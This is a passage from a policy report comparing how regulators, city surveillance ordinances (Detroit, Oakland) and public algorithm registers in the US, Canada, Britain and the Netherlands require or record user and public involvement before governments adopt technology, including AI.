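The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has a more demanding system. Its guidance, FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), centres on "critical tasks", which could cause serious harm if a user does them wrongly or not at all. Setting the dose on an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, is an obvious example. A manufacturer whose device involves such tasks would normally proceed as follows:

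1. It identifies the groups of people who will use the device, where they will use it and which tasks are critical.
2. It tries early designs with users and corrects the problems they run into.
3. It tests the final design under realistic conditions, with at least 15 people from each distinct group.
4. It reports the errors people made on critical tasks, why they made them and what risk remains.

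If nurses use a pump in hospital and patients use it at home, the manufacturer needs at least 30 participants, and it cannot make up for a shortage of patients with extra nurses. Emergo by UL's *Top 5 dos and don'ts* advises manufacturers not to test their favourite medical experts, or their own employees except in the rare case where employees are the only users. ONC, by contrast, asked for 10 participants per function, and two of the vendors in Ratwani's study had tested employees.

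FDA specialists review the results as a routine part of the approval process, according to NAMSA's *The Regulatory Framework for Human Factors and Usability Engineering in Medical Devices*. If the evidence is weak, they can ask for more testing, hold up the application or refuse it. Emergo by UL (2023) says that regulators "frequently" defer or reject applications without good enough usability data. That word is imprecise, and Emergo is a consultancy that helps companies with such testing, so it has an interest in making the threat sound serious. Even an exact count of refusals would miss the manufacturers who redesigned a screen because they expected reviewers to object.

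Many manufacturers also follow IEC 62366-1, an international standard for designing safe user interfaces. It requires much the same steps as the FDA but does not specify a number of participants. MedDeviceGuide's *IEC 62366 usability engineering guide* explains that the standard covers usability only where it affects safety, so a manufacturer need not address mistakes that cannot hurt anyone, even if the device frustrates its users. A benefits agency that copied this approach would have to define harm, and the definition should include a claimant going without money for three weeks because a caseworker misread a score.

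It is harder to tell whether human factors review has made devices safer, because the number of accident reports also depends on how many devices are in use and how willing hospitals are to report, and both change over time. The reports also leave out faults that testing catches before launch. The FDA's system shows more clearly that a regulator can make companies carry out proper tests than how many injuries those tests have prevented.

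### Facing a panel

British government departments have to defend their user research in person. Since 2014, their online services have had to meet the Service Standard, a set of requirements run by the Government Digital Service (GDS). The first requirement is to understand users and their needs. Departments must pass assessments at each stage of development, according to Civil Service World's *GDS to reinvent Service Standard* (2026). Softwire's *Government leaders need to take the GDS service standard seriously*, an account by a technology supplier, describes a panel of designers, user researchers and technical specialists who spend about half a day with the team. The panel meets the team at the end of "alpha", when the team is still trying out prototypes, and again in "beta", when real users try the service.

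Failing an assessment at alpha can improve a service because the team has not yet built much of it. *What we've learned from almost 100 assessments* (Government Digital Service, 2015) describes a service that failed because the team had modelled it too closely on a paper form and missed the chance to test bolder designs. The team simplified the process, removed unnecessary fields and passed when it came back. Some teams fail because they began research too late. *Passing the user research points in your service assessment* (Government Digital Service, 2016) describes teams that had done little research before they started designing, and very little in users' own surroundings afterwards.

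Panels also ask what the research changed. One panel told a team building a digital skills record for care workers to assess whether its user research warranted a different design. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *DHSC Skills Record Working in Care alpha reassessment* (2025), the team may well have made such changes, but it had not shown the panel any evidence of them. The team did more work and met the requirement at its reassessment, where the panel praised the team's deeper knowledge of care workers. Panels can also ask follow-up questions when a team's answers are vague.

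These cases are hard to turn into a meaningful pass rate because departments assess many smaller services themselves, and one service may go through several assessments. A high rate could mean that teams prepare well or that panels are lenient. GDS has since replaced the pass-or-fail verdict with red, amber and green ratings. *Service assessments*, by Zaizi, another supplier, welcomes the change because everyone had come to treat "not met" as a failure, although official guidance said otherwise. An amber rating lets a team continue while it fixes a problem, and a red one sends it back for reassessment. The new system is easier on teams, but it gives them less reason to fix users' problems before moving on.

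The assessments may soon matter less. In July 2026 GDS announced that it was reworking the standard to move from a "static, assessment-led model to a living system" that covers a service's whole life. Government Digital Service's *Evolving the Service Standard for the future of public services* (2026) presents this as the next step for a successful policy. Checks that continue after launch would suit AI, which vendors keep updating. But if the fixed assessments are removed, panels will lose the points at which they can stop a team.

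The standard would not have applied to Cherwell's risk scoring, because it binds central government and not councils. Even in a central department, panels assess the service the public uses, so a team could pass with an excellent claim form while software behind it sorted claimants into risk groups.

### Asking for acceptability

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments and technologies to use, takes a lighter approach. It published its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* in 2018 and revised it in 2022 to cover AI more fully. Under the framework, companies should show that a product serves its intended users acceptably. They should show that these users took part in designing, developing or testing it, and provide data on how satisfied they were.

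The word "or" makes this requirement easy to satisfy, because a company can test a finished app with a few patients without involving anyone in its design. Satisfaction data is also among the easiest evidence to stage. The framework is guidance for companies and health service buyers, and NICE does not certify products for meeting it. A hospital can turn down a product whose maker involved no patients, but it can also buy the product anyway.

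### What made some schemes stricter

| Scheme | Who reviews | What the reviewer sees | What happens if the evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health record certification | A private body paid by the vendor | The vendor's report; from the 2026 rule, an attestation | Vendors with no stated design process still received certificates |
| FDA human factors review | Government specialists | Test results, including errors on critical tasks and their causes | More tests, delay or refusal |
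| UK service assessment | A panel of practitioners | The team's research, and its answers to questions | Fixes to make, or a reassessment |
| NICE framework | The buyer, if it chooses | Whatever the company provides | The buyer decides |

Payment by vendors may help explain the failures in health-record certification, since a certifier that annoys its customers may lose them. But it can't be the whole explanation, because European device makers also pay the private bodies that review their higher-risk products. The health-record certifiers also had a narrower job. They had to check that a document contained certain items, and they did not do even that reliably. FDA reviewers and British panels have to judge whether the evidence is convincing, and they can go back to the company or team with questions.

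Reviewers also need access to details. An FDA reviewer who reads that four of 15 nurses entered the wrong dose, and why, can disagree with the manufacturer's view that the risk is acceptable, which would not be possible with only an average satisfaction score. The same reasoning supports attaching an unedited statement from claimants to a participation record.

The timing of a review affects whether reviewers are willing to reject a product. A certifier that rejected a health record system already running in hundreds of hospitals would have caused trouble for the hospitals as well as the vendor, whereas a British panel that rejects a prototype delays the team by a few months. An agency that wants its reviewer to be able to reject an AI system should therefore schedule the review before it signs the contract.

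This comparison cannot prove that any one of these features made the difference, because the FDA also has legal powers, specialist staff and industry fees, and it deals with products that can kill people within minutes. A council could not pay for that kind of review. It might manage a half-day panel for a large purchase, but it could hardly convene one for every cheap AI subscription.

None of these schemes gives users a say in whether anybody buys the product. A council could test its claim-scoring software to FDA standards, show that caseworkers read the scores correctly and claimants understand the letters, and report every mistake. But a claimant who thought the council should not score people at all would have no way to record that view in the test tasks, and the product would still pass. Patients had even less of a role in certifying health records software, because the testers were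 meant to be clinicians.

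## What happened when cities required public review before buying surveillance technology?

By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed laws on "community control over police surveillance", according to Pandey and Saxena. Under a typical law, the police cannot buy a camera network or face recognition software until the public has had a chance to comment and elected councillors have voted. These laws come closer than any other existing rules to making participation a legal precondition of a public purchase.

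### The steps a department has to follow

Detroit's law, the Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance, is a fairly typical example. City of Detroit's *Ordinance No. 2021-17* (2021) sets out this procedure:

1. The department that wants the technology writes a report on 14 subjects, including its purpose, its cost, the data it collects, who will share that data, and how it might harm civil rights. The police write theirs with the Board of Police Commissioners, a civilian oversight body.
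2. The department posts the report on the city's website at least 14 days before any meeting on the purchase.
3. Residents comment at the council committee's meeting, and again if the full council considers the request in formal session. The council can also call a special hearing.
4. The council votes. It may approve the purchase only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil rights, and that the technology will not have a disparate impact on any group.
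5. The department keeps to the uses described in its report, and publishes yearly figures on costs, complaints and misuse. The police need the Board's permission for any other use.

The ordinance closes some of the gaps in ordinary purchasing rules. It applies even when the city pays nothing, so a gift like the predictive software that Palantir donated to the New Orleans police would need a vote. It also explicitly covers predictive policing software. But it leaves out body-worn cameras, and if three-quarters of the council agree, the police can sign a non-disclosure agreement with a vendor, after which the public disclosure requirements no longer apply.

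Advocates usually want residents to be able to sue a city that skips a required step, but Detroit's ordinance has no such clause. It also gives residents no share in the decision, so their role counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. The council must still consider whether to buy the technology at all, and it can refuse.

### Detroit before the ordinance

Detroit's council was already voting on surveillance contracts before 2021. It approved a $1,048,444 face recognition contract for the police on 25 July 2017, according to *City Resolution 2017-18* (2017), a record from the Detroit Financial Review Commission, the state body that then oversaw the city's finances. This contradicts Pandey and Saxena, who write that the police signed the contract without the council's approval. The contract was item 12 on a list of 38, between a contract for IT staff and the renovation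 of a police building, and its entry was a single line. The city had asked for a system that could handle at least 100 live video feeds at once, according to *America Under Watch*, a report from Georgetown University.

Elected representatives therefore voted on the purchase, but the public had no assurance that anyone had examined what the technology would do. According to WXYZ's *Facial recognition controversy*, Councillor Mary Sheffield felt after the vote that the council should have to do more before the next one, and she began calling for an ordinance.

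Detroit's facial recognition contract expired in July 2020. The police wanted to extend it but said they needed more "community outreach" first, according to WXYZ's *Detroit City Council votes to renew DPD's facial recognition contract*. By then they had arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his wife and children, and jailed him for 30 hours because the software had misidentified him as a thief. When the council met in September, 32 people spoke, most of them against the software, according to WWJ's *Detroit council OKs contract for controversial facial recognition software*. But the council voted six to three to approve $219,984 for two more years of upgrades and maintenance.

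Councillor James Tate said he voted for Detroit's police face recognition contract because many victims of crime did not feel safe and wanted every available tool. The software affects both victims and the people it misidentifies, and a public hearing cannot show how many people in either group share a particular view. According to Michigan Public's *Detroit City Council passes police facial recognition contract* (2020), the police said they had used face recognition 106 times that year and that it had helped them make 12 arrests. Those figures do not show how many searches pointed to the wrong person, or how many of the arrests the police would have made without the software.

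### The exception for emergencies

The council passed the ordinance in May 2021, with an exception for "exigent circumstances", meaning emergencies too urgent for the usual review. Tawana Petty, an activist who had supported an earlier draft, objected that the police would define the term, the council would approve the exception in closed session, and repeated extensions could negate the policy. BridgeDetroit's *Detroiters get oversight of surveillance technology, but is it enough?* quotes her, and Pandey and Saxena describe the clause similarly.

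The ordinance does not define exigent circumstances, so the department itself first decides whether they exist. Critics feared that the police would treat a protest as an emergency. A department can use unapproved technology for 30 days without asking anyone, then request any number of extensions of up to 30 days each.

Petty was wrong about the closed session, though, because the clause does not let the council approve an emergency in secret. A department has to request each extension from the council, and the police also have to ask the Board of Police Commissioners. Nothing in the clause allows those requests to be heard in private. The department must report to the council within 45 days of the end of the emergency, and the council may then agree to hear answers to its questions in private, so the public might never hear the full explanation.

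### A report posted too late

The first big dispute under the ordinance did not involve an emergency. ShotSpotter is a network of sensors that detects gunfire and sends its location to the police. Detroit had used it in parts of two precincts since 2020, and in 2022 the police asked the council to extend that contract and to approve another for more of the city. Michigan Court of Appeals' *Eagan v City of Detroit* (2025) sets out what followed:

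- The requests were on a council committee's agenda in June, July and September, but the police had not posted a report.
- On 12 September the council president asked for one. The police chief supplied it two days later, but it did not go on the city's website.
- The council approved the extension on 27 September, and the report went online the next day.
- The council approved the expansion on 11 October.

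Residents sued. The city argued that the ordinance did not apply, because it exempts new models of "previously approved" technology and the police already had ShotSpotter. A trial judge ruled for the city in 2023, but the appeal court reversed part of that decision in October 2025. It held that only approval under the ordinance counts, so both contracts had to go through the full procedure. It also held that the police had posted the report too late. A participation requirement for AI would need equally clear wording, since most agencies will already have some AI when the rule takes effect and could claim that each later purchase is only a new version of it.

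The residents won less than they might have hoped. They had also complained that the report was too thin, but the court found it adequate because the ordinance sets no standard for the quality of the answers. The judges doubted that the ordinance offered any remedy for the late posting, noted that the police had held meetings with residents that summer, and left the question of a remedy to the trial court. BridgeDetroit reported that the city's chief lawyer said the ruling did not void the use of ShotSpotter. By then the sensors had been running under the new contracts for three years.

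The court let the residents sue, even though the ordinance gives them no explicit right to. Several of them lived in a precinct with sensors, which gave them a stake that people elsewhere in Detroit did not have. On similar reasoning, a claimant whom a council's software had scored might be better placed than a campaign group to challenge a missing consultation, though courts outside Michigan apply other tests.

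### How well Detroit kept to its own rules

The late report was part of a wider pattern. When BridgeDetroit, a local news site, reviewed the ordinance in late 2023, it could not find any of the annual surveillance reports online. The most recent annual report from the police dated from 2019. The council approved $64,650 for police fingerprint scanners without a specification report, because the police had used such scanners since 2018. The parking department filed a report on its licence plate readers but stated in it that they did not count as surveillance equipment, although the ordinance lists them by name.

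Some departments filed reports they thought were not required. The fire department reported on its drones although the city considered the department exempt, and the police reported on a $5 million expansion of their license plate readers. The City of Detroit's *City CIOGS Spec Reports and Documents* includes a July 2025 report on cameras for buses.

The police published the required report on the plate readers, but part of the public discussion was still based on a misunderstanding of what the cameras would do. The report explained that the police could not use the cameras for traffic enforcement. Yet according to BridgeDetroit, virtually every resident who spoke in favor of the contract believed the cameras would reduce speeding.

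Detroit's council considered ShotSpotter again in 2026. *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to extend gunshot detection tech* (Dailey, 2026) describes about two hours of public comment on a nine-month extension costing $2.1 million. A mother said that her seven-year-old son would have died without ShotSpotter. Opponents cited the vendor's own figures for 2024 and 2025, when police responded to 24,225 alerts. Police recovered shell casings in just over 12% of cases, and a first responder gave aid to a victim in less than 1%. Less than 1% could still be up to about 240 incidents, but the figures don't show how many victims would have gone without help without an alert.

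All three members of the committee that examined the contract opposed it, and the full council approved it by five votes to four. Tate, a longtime supporter, switched sides over the price, which seems to have mattered more than anything residents said about surveillance. Another councillor, who had opposed the 2022 expansion, voted for the extension. The police said they needed the extension to keep gunshot detection running while the city considered seeking competing bids.

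### Oakland's commission

Oakland went further than Detroit by creating a permanent body of residents to review surveillance. The city set up this Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016, after residents organised against the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance project at the Port of Oakland. A later ordinance requires the council to consider the commission's recommendation before approving any surveillance technology. The council must also find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safeguarded.

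The ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group, welcomed the ordinance. Its statement, *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies*, described the ordinance as requiring approval from both the commission and the council. But in the wording that Pandey and Saxena quote from the ordinance, the commission can only make a recommendation, and the council has the power to refuse.

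The commission has nine seats, one for each of the seven council districts and one each for the mayor and the at-large councillor. Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) lists two of them as vacant. The members are volunteers with no full-time staff, so they depend on the police for information about proposed police purchases. In a 2021 lawsuit, the group Secure Justice accused the police and the city attorney's office of breaking the ordinance by not handing over documents the commission had asked for. Pandey and Saxena treat the case as a sign that the model was failing for lack of staff. Even when a city has to consult a commission, the commission can still know too little to give useful advice, and getting documents through a lawsuit is slow.

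Much of the commission's work is routine. In April 2026, according to its minutes, it sent a police report to the council with a favourable recommendation after the police agreed to state in the report that they had found no violations of the city's surveillance policy (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2026). A reviewer that approves most requests may be too lenient, or departments may have learned what it will accept.

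### The fight over Flock cameras

Oakland's biggest recent dispute concerned Flock Safety, a company whose cameras read the number plates of passing cars. The California Highway Patrol was already running about 300 of them in the city, according to KTVU's *Oakland committee votes down expansion of Flock cameras amid heated debate*. The police wanted the city to have its own two-year contract, with up to 40 more cameras and the ability to add feeds from private cameras.

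Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025) reports that the commission voted 4–2 against the plan in October 2025, partly because of concerns about how the data might be shared. Two commissioners resigned the following month, frustrated with elected officials who pressed ahead despite such concerns. One of them, the former chair Brian Hofer, sued the city, alleging that it had failed to follow its own rules. About 200 people then signed up to speak at a council committee meeting. Residents were split over the cameras, and the committee's 2–2 vote kept the contract from going forward.

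That lasted about a month. Another committee put the contract on a fast track, and in December the full council approved it by seven votes to one, at a cost of $2.25 million. Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network* lists the conditions the council added:

- no sharing of data with immigration authorities, or for other states' investigations of reproductive or gender-related care
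- approval by two people before the police share data with anyone new
- an independent audit every quarter
- a call for competing bids within 18 months

The commission lost the vote, but these conditions directly address its concern about data sharing. The resignations, the lawsuit and the 200 people who wanted to speak all added pressure on the same issue, so it is impossible to know how much the commission achieved by itself. It did make the issue public two months before the vote, while the council could still change the terms.

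By 24 August 2026, eight months after the approval, the city and Flock had still not executed the contract, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026). Meanwhile, the police had asked to let officers search the plate data for more reasons, and residents had written to the council to oppose it.

### How often review stops or changes a purchase

Both cities eventually approved every contested contract described here. In Oakland, opposition substantially changed the terms. In Detroit, it helped bring about a new law, and in 2026 the council came within one vote of refusing to extend its ShotSpotter contract. These few cases don't show how often cities approve such purchases, because reporters tend to cover disputes and a department that expects a refusal may never make the request.

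Detroit's ordinance requires the council to publish every April how many surveillance technology requests it received, approved and rejected. When BridgeDetroit looked for this report in 2023, it learned that the council would release it only in response to a freedom of information request.

Cities also drop surveillance contracts for other reasons. Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025) cites an NBC News count of eight cities that had paused or cancelled Flock contracts since that summer. Flock said it had signed 800 contracts during the year. The cancellations followed a national backlash, so they would not show whether an ordinance makes a city more likely to refuse a contract.

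Arguments over surveillance also continued in other cities after they passed ordinances. Seattle replaced its earlier rules with stronger ones in 2017, according to tldrgov's summary of a council meeting, *Gender Equity, Safe Communities, and New Americans Committee* (2017). In November 2026, a councillor in San Diego, which also has an ordinance, pressed the police chief about the use of Flock cameras, according to *San Diego Council Questions Police on Flock Cameras* (2026), from the campaign site DeFlock The USA.

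### Delay, cost and the case for going slowly

Police departments argue that surveillance tools save lives and make up for a shortage of officers. If they are right, any delay does harm. Oakland's police pointed to a 42% fall in vehicle theft in 2025 (Hoodline, 2025). If the cameras caused much of that fall, a slow review could mean that more residents have their cars stolen. But comparing two years in one city cannot separate the effect of the cameras from everything else that affects theft. The existing cameras also stayed in place during the council's review, which delayed only the additional ones.

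The review itself need not take long. In Detroit, the police chief produced the ShotSpotter report two days after the council president asked for it, and the ordinance adds a 14-day wait. If the police had posted the report before the June meeting, they could have complied without delaying either vote. Some of the report's answers were brief, though, and a more careful report would take more work. In Oakland, about two months passed between the commission's vote and the council's. The longest delay there came after the approval, when the city was no longer waiting for residents or the commission. Negotiating the new conditions may have contributed to that delay.

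Ramis Wadood, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan, told BridgeDetroit that review was "a necessary burden" because slowing the process gives the public time to step in. Oakland's experience partly supports his argument, since opponents there used the time to win conditions. Detroit's experience supports it less, because the police held meetings with residents about ShotSpotter throughout the summer of 2022 but did not post the document meant to inform them until late September.

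Review can also begin too late to leave a real choice. In 2026 Detroit's council voted on ShotSpotter on the day the old contract expired, although its committee had had the request since 12 May. In March 2026 Berkeley, which has its own surveillance ordinance, postponed a decision on Flock until June. The council then added a meeting in May because its existing contract would run out in July, according to a memo from the city's police oversight board (Berkeley PAB, 2026). Refusing to renew a contract that is about to lapse means switching off a system the police already rely on, with no time to arrange a replacement. Councillors with doubts may then vote for a short extension and promise to look at alternatives later.

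## What do public algorithm registers show?

Few government AI systems get public hearings like those in Detroit and Oakland. For the rest, the easiest place to look for signs of user involvement is often an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithmic or AI systems that a government uses. Each entry has fields for the system's name, purpose, owner, supplier and data. The US federal register also has a field on consulting users. The Canadian, British and Dutch national registers have no separate field for this, so an agency's entry could look much the same whether it consulted users well or not at all.

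### What the US inventory asks

US federal agencies must update their inventories of AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 23 fields that can apply to any use. Agencies describe in their own words what problem the AI should solve, what benefits they expect and what the system produces. They also state who supplied the AI, whether it involves personal information, and whether it is in development, on trial, deployed or retired. They can report some routine uses together, such as drafting documents or transcribing meetings. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to report.

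For fully deployed high-impact AI, OMB adds nine questions about safeguards. The last asks what steps the agency has taken to consult end users and the public and to use their feedback, which matches the feedback option in M-25-21. Agencies can describe expected benefits in their own words, but they answer the consultation question by selecting options from a list. The entry therefore can't record how many people took part, what they objected to or whether anything changed. The question also groups end users with the public, so an agency that has heard only from its own staff may still be able to select an option.

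### What agencies answered

The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses, of which 445 are high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tabulation of the file that OMB published, sorts the safeguard answers for those 445 uses as follows:

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 47 | 81 | – | 317 |
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
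| Training for operators | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

The two totals match those in Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The consultation figures come from AI Analytics alone, which had to group answers that agencies had worded differently. Because agencies could select several consultation methods, "established" probably means only that they selected at least one.

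Agencies reported consultation for about 11% of high-impact uses, slightly more often than any of the other seven safeguards. They reported it for ten more uses than had a finished impact assessment, and for nearly three times as many as had an appeal process. This is probably because consultation is the easiest safeguard to claim. An agency can meet the duty with a feedback form, but an appeal process needs staff who can overturn a decision.

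### Why the blanks are hard to interpret

Agencies may have consulted people about some of the 317 high-impact AI uses (71% of the total) for which they left the field blank. As AI Analytics notes, leaving a field blank is not the same as denying that the work was done. In many cases agencies did not have to answer, because the questions apply only to fully deployed uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 215 high-impact uses, nearly half the national total, but had only 90 in deployment by April 2026, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. More than half of its high-impact uses were therefore exempt from the questions.

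An agency could also leave a field unfinished in January without breaking the rule, because agencies had to publish their inventories by 28 January 2026 but had until 3 April to put the safeguards in place. OMB told agencies to update their inventories as they complied, and Government Executive reports that the combined file was last changed on 14 April.

The file may not include every update. FedScoop found that VA had filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed uses, but the tabulation shows only 47 uses across the entire government with consultation established. Either some of VA's answers are missing from the file, or its answers on consultation were weaker than "established" for at least 43 uses.

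Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) covers only deployed high-impact uses, which is a fairer basis, and finds that more than 85% lack some of the required information about safeguards. But that group would presumably include any use for which the agency consulted people but set up no appeal process. The share of deployed high-impact uses with reported consultation is therefore probably higher than 11%, though it can't be calculated from these totals.

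Agencies also differ in what they include in the inventory. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, mainly because it began to include research and development, as it told FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The Department of Health and Human Services listed the most uses of any agency, 447, but classed only two as high-impact, so it has few consultation questions to answer.

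### How an agency can make the question go away

Agencies can rebut the presumption that a use is high-impact, and they did so for 110 uses in the inventory. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the output was not a principal basis for decisions. They moved eight uses into the riskier class. Of the matched uses that were already in that class in 2024, 85% stayed there.

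Some agencies reclassified systems around the April deadline. According to FedScoop, the Department of Energy stopped treating two Microsoft Copilot products as high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. VA moved four deployed uses back to development or retired them. After each change, the agency no longer had to answer the questions about that system. The changes may all have been correct; few people would expect a records system, for example, to threaten anyone's rights. But they also reduce the number of unanswered questions, so a reader who looks only at that number would mistake reclassification for progress.

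The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the standards, as M-25-21 requires. Other departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update. FedScoop reported no case of an agency stopping a system specifically because the agency had not consulted users.

### Homeland Security's entries

A completed entry can still leave things unexplained, as one from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shows. DHS officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people's faces and fingerprints during immigration enforcement and compare them with government records. *Mobile Fortify*, the department's inventory entry from January 2026, lists the app as operational from 20 May 2025. Although the app had been in use for eight months, the entry lists end-user feedback as "In-progress", along with testing, impact assessment, independent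 review and appeals.

The app's end users, in the ordinary software sense, are the officers who hold the phone. DHS could complete the feedback field by asking these officers whether the app was quick and easy to use. The people they photograph have a different interest, because a false match could lead to their detention. No field specifically records whether DHS heard from the people photographed or from anyone representing them.

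In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The Mobile Fortify entry is consistent with that finding because "In-progress" counts as an answer. By June, DHS had changed its answer on monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, and reported that it had "sufficient monitoring protocols". EconoTimes points out that the entry contained no monitoring results and no rate of correct matches.

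Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) are harsher in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, published in October by the legal site Just Security. They argue that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency have not met even the minimal transparency standards that the Trump administration set, and that the public cannot judge the risks of particular systems from the inventory. They and the auditors can both be right, because the auditors checked whether the department had supplied information, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford asked whether it was useful to the public. An earlier audit by the department's inspector general, also described by EconoTimes, found 66 uses of AI that DHS had kept off the public inventory without formal justification.

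DHS published a fuller update in July 2026, three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares it with the January version. The department had filled in most of the safeguard fields. But when it returned a licence plate reader to pilot status, it deleted all the safeguard answers for that tool, which had been "in progress". It also downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without giving a reason, and erased answers it had already completed. If those answers had recorded a consultation with travellers, the current inventory would no longer show it.

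The update also had better entries. DHS explained why it had downgraded a database of visa applicants, and it raised a tool for airport screening to high-impact. It also retired the "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. Immigrants and their advocates had an interest in that decision, but the inventory gives no reason for it. A researcher at Brookings told FedScoop she guessed that the score hadn't worked as intended. The entry would look the same if objections from affected people had persuaded the agency to drop it.

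### Canada's register of 409 systems

Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 departments and agencies. They counted the answers in the standard fields, such as who built a system and whether it was in use. They then coded the written descriptions using a three-part framework for public-sector algorithms, which covers the algorithm (its data, type of advice and uncertainty), the organisation (its resources, training and laws) and the judgement of the staff. One researcher coded the descriptions first, then all four discussed and revised the codes. They did not measure how consistently different coders would classify the same entry.

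The register's fields cover a system's purpose, capabilities, data sources, developer, primary users, status and results. None of the fields that Das and colleagues list is about consultation, although the questionnaire that Canadian departments complete for automated decisions includes a question about whether they have consulted clients or unions.

About 86% of the systems are meant for government employees, but this field records only who operates a system, and those systems can still affect claimants and other members of the public. Border officers, for example, use the agency's Fuzzy Search, which flags travellers as possible risks and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The entry gives little detail on how officers treat a flag, so a traveller cannot tell whether it leads to a routine second look or something more serious. Another system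 identifies employment insurance cases where recalculating the benefit would change nothing. As with Cherwell's risk scoring, staff operate the system but it affects claimants.

Das and colleagues found that departments wrote mostly about efficiency and technical capability. Departments rarely explained how they trained staff to interpret a system's output, and many entries did not mention possible errors. The researchers conclude that the register gives affected people little insight into how officials reach decisions or how to challenge a harmful one. They call this "visibility without contestability". They also could not find Chinook, a widely criticised tool for processing visa applications, under that name. The immigration department either left it out or listed it under a different name, so an applicant who had heard of Chinook could not find it.

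*Bureaucratic Silences* argues more broadly that a register shapes what people think AI in government is. If every entry describes a tool that saves time, readers will tend to ask whether it really does, rather than whether the department should use it. This is plausible, but the study cannot establish it, because the researchers read the entries and did not study anyone reading them. They also did not examine the systems or talk to the staff who use them. A department may have involved users without saying so in its entry, especially as the form did not ask.

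Many of the missing details would add little to the least consequential entries. For example, a chatbot that helps staff search their department's own documents does not need a panel of claimants. However, the register names vendors and shows that several departments adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot built by the broadcasting regulator. If the regulator's entry had also recorded what its staff disliked about the chatbot, the later departments could have learned this before committing to it.

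### The European registers

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in for each algorithmic tool. It covers the tool's purpose, how staff use it in decisions, the data, the risks, and how people can appeal. A department can mention user research in its description, but the template has no dedicated question about who took part. The government announced in February 2024 that the standard would be compulsory for central departments. By January 2025 public bodies had published only 33 records, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress that March. The standard is optional for councils, so Cherwell has no duty to publish a record of its scoring.

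The Netherlands opened its national register in December 2022, and publishing in it is voluntary. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems. Only 5% were in the register, though many of the systems were experiments or minor internal tools, which the government had not prioritised. Ministries later aimed to register at least their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. Even complete coverage would not show whether users participated, because the Dutch form likewise has no field for who was involved, though it covers purpose, legal basis, human oversight and risk management.

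Amsterdam and Helsinki had started earlier, in September 2020, with registers of only a handful of systems each. Helsinki's included chatbots and a tool for managing library stock, and Amsterdam's included one that helped the city look for illegal holiday lets. Both cities invited residents to send feedback on the entries, but they had already adopted the systems, so this was closer to the feedback option in US policy than to participation in a purchase.

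The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the two registers as a model for others. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that such registers risk becoming "ethics theater". They argued that presenting a few systems as neutral technical services takes AI out of its political context, particularly the use of algorithms to police people on welfare. Their commentary draws on fieldwork about digital welfare states, but the registers were then too new for it to show what they would achieve over time. The Court of Audit's coverage figures nevertheless support part of the criticism, because a government that chooses which systems to list can leave out those that the people affected would most want to discuss.

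### Who reads the entries

There is little evidence on whether ordinary people use algorithm registers. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) reports discussions that the research firm BritainThinks held with a small group of members of the public for the British government's data ethics centre, before Britain designed its standard. Participants wanted a short explanation at the point where an algorithm affected them, with fuller details available for experts and anyone else interested. Their answers are weak evidence of how people use a real register, because they were describing what they would like from one that did not exist yet. Page-visit counts would not settle the question either, because they would include officials and vendors.

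Journalists, researchers and campaigners use the American inventory. They compared the January and July versions and noticed the fields that Homeland Security had deleted. An agency that expects this attention has some reason to fill in the form carefully. But a claim that an agency consulted users is much harder to check, because the field does not identify a meeting, a date or a participating organisation that a reporter could contact.

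## What do impact assessment regimes show?

An algorithm register usually describes a system that an agency already has, but an impact assessment should come earlier, while the agency can still change its plans. The completed Canadian and European assessments described here mostly record officials consulting other officials. This suggests that requiring agencies to write about the people a system affects is not enough to make agencies involve them.

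### From answers to an impact level
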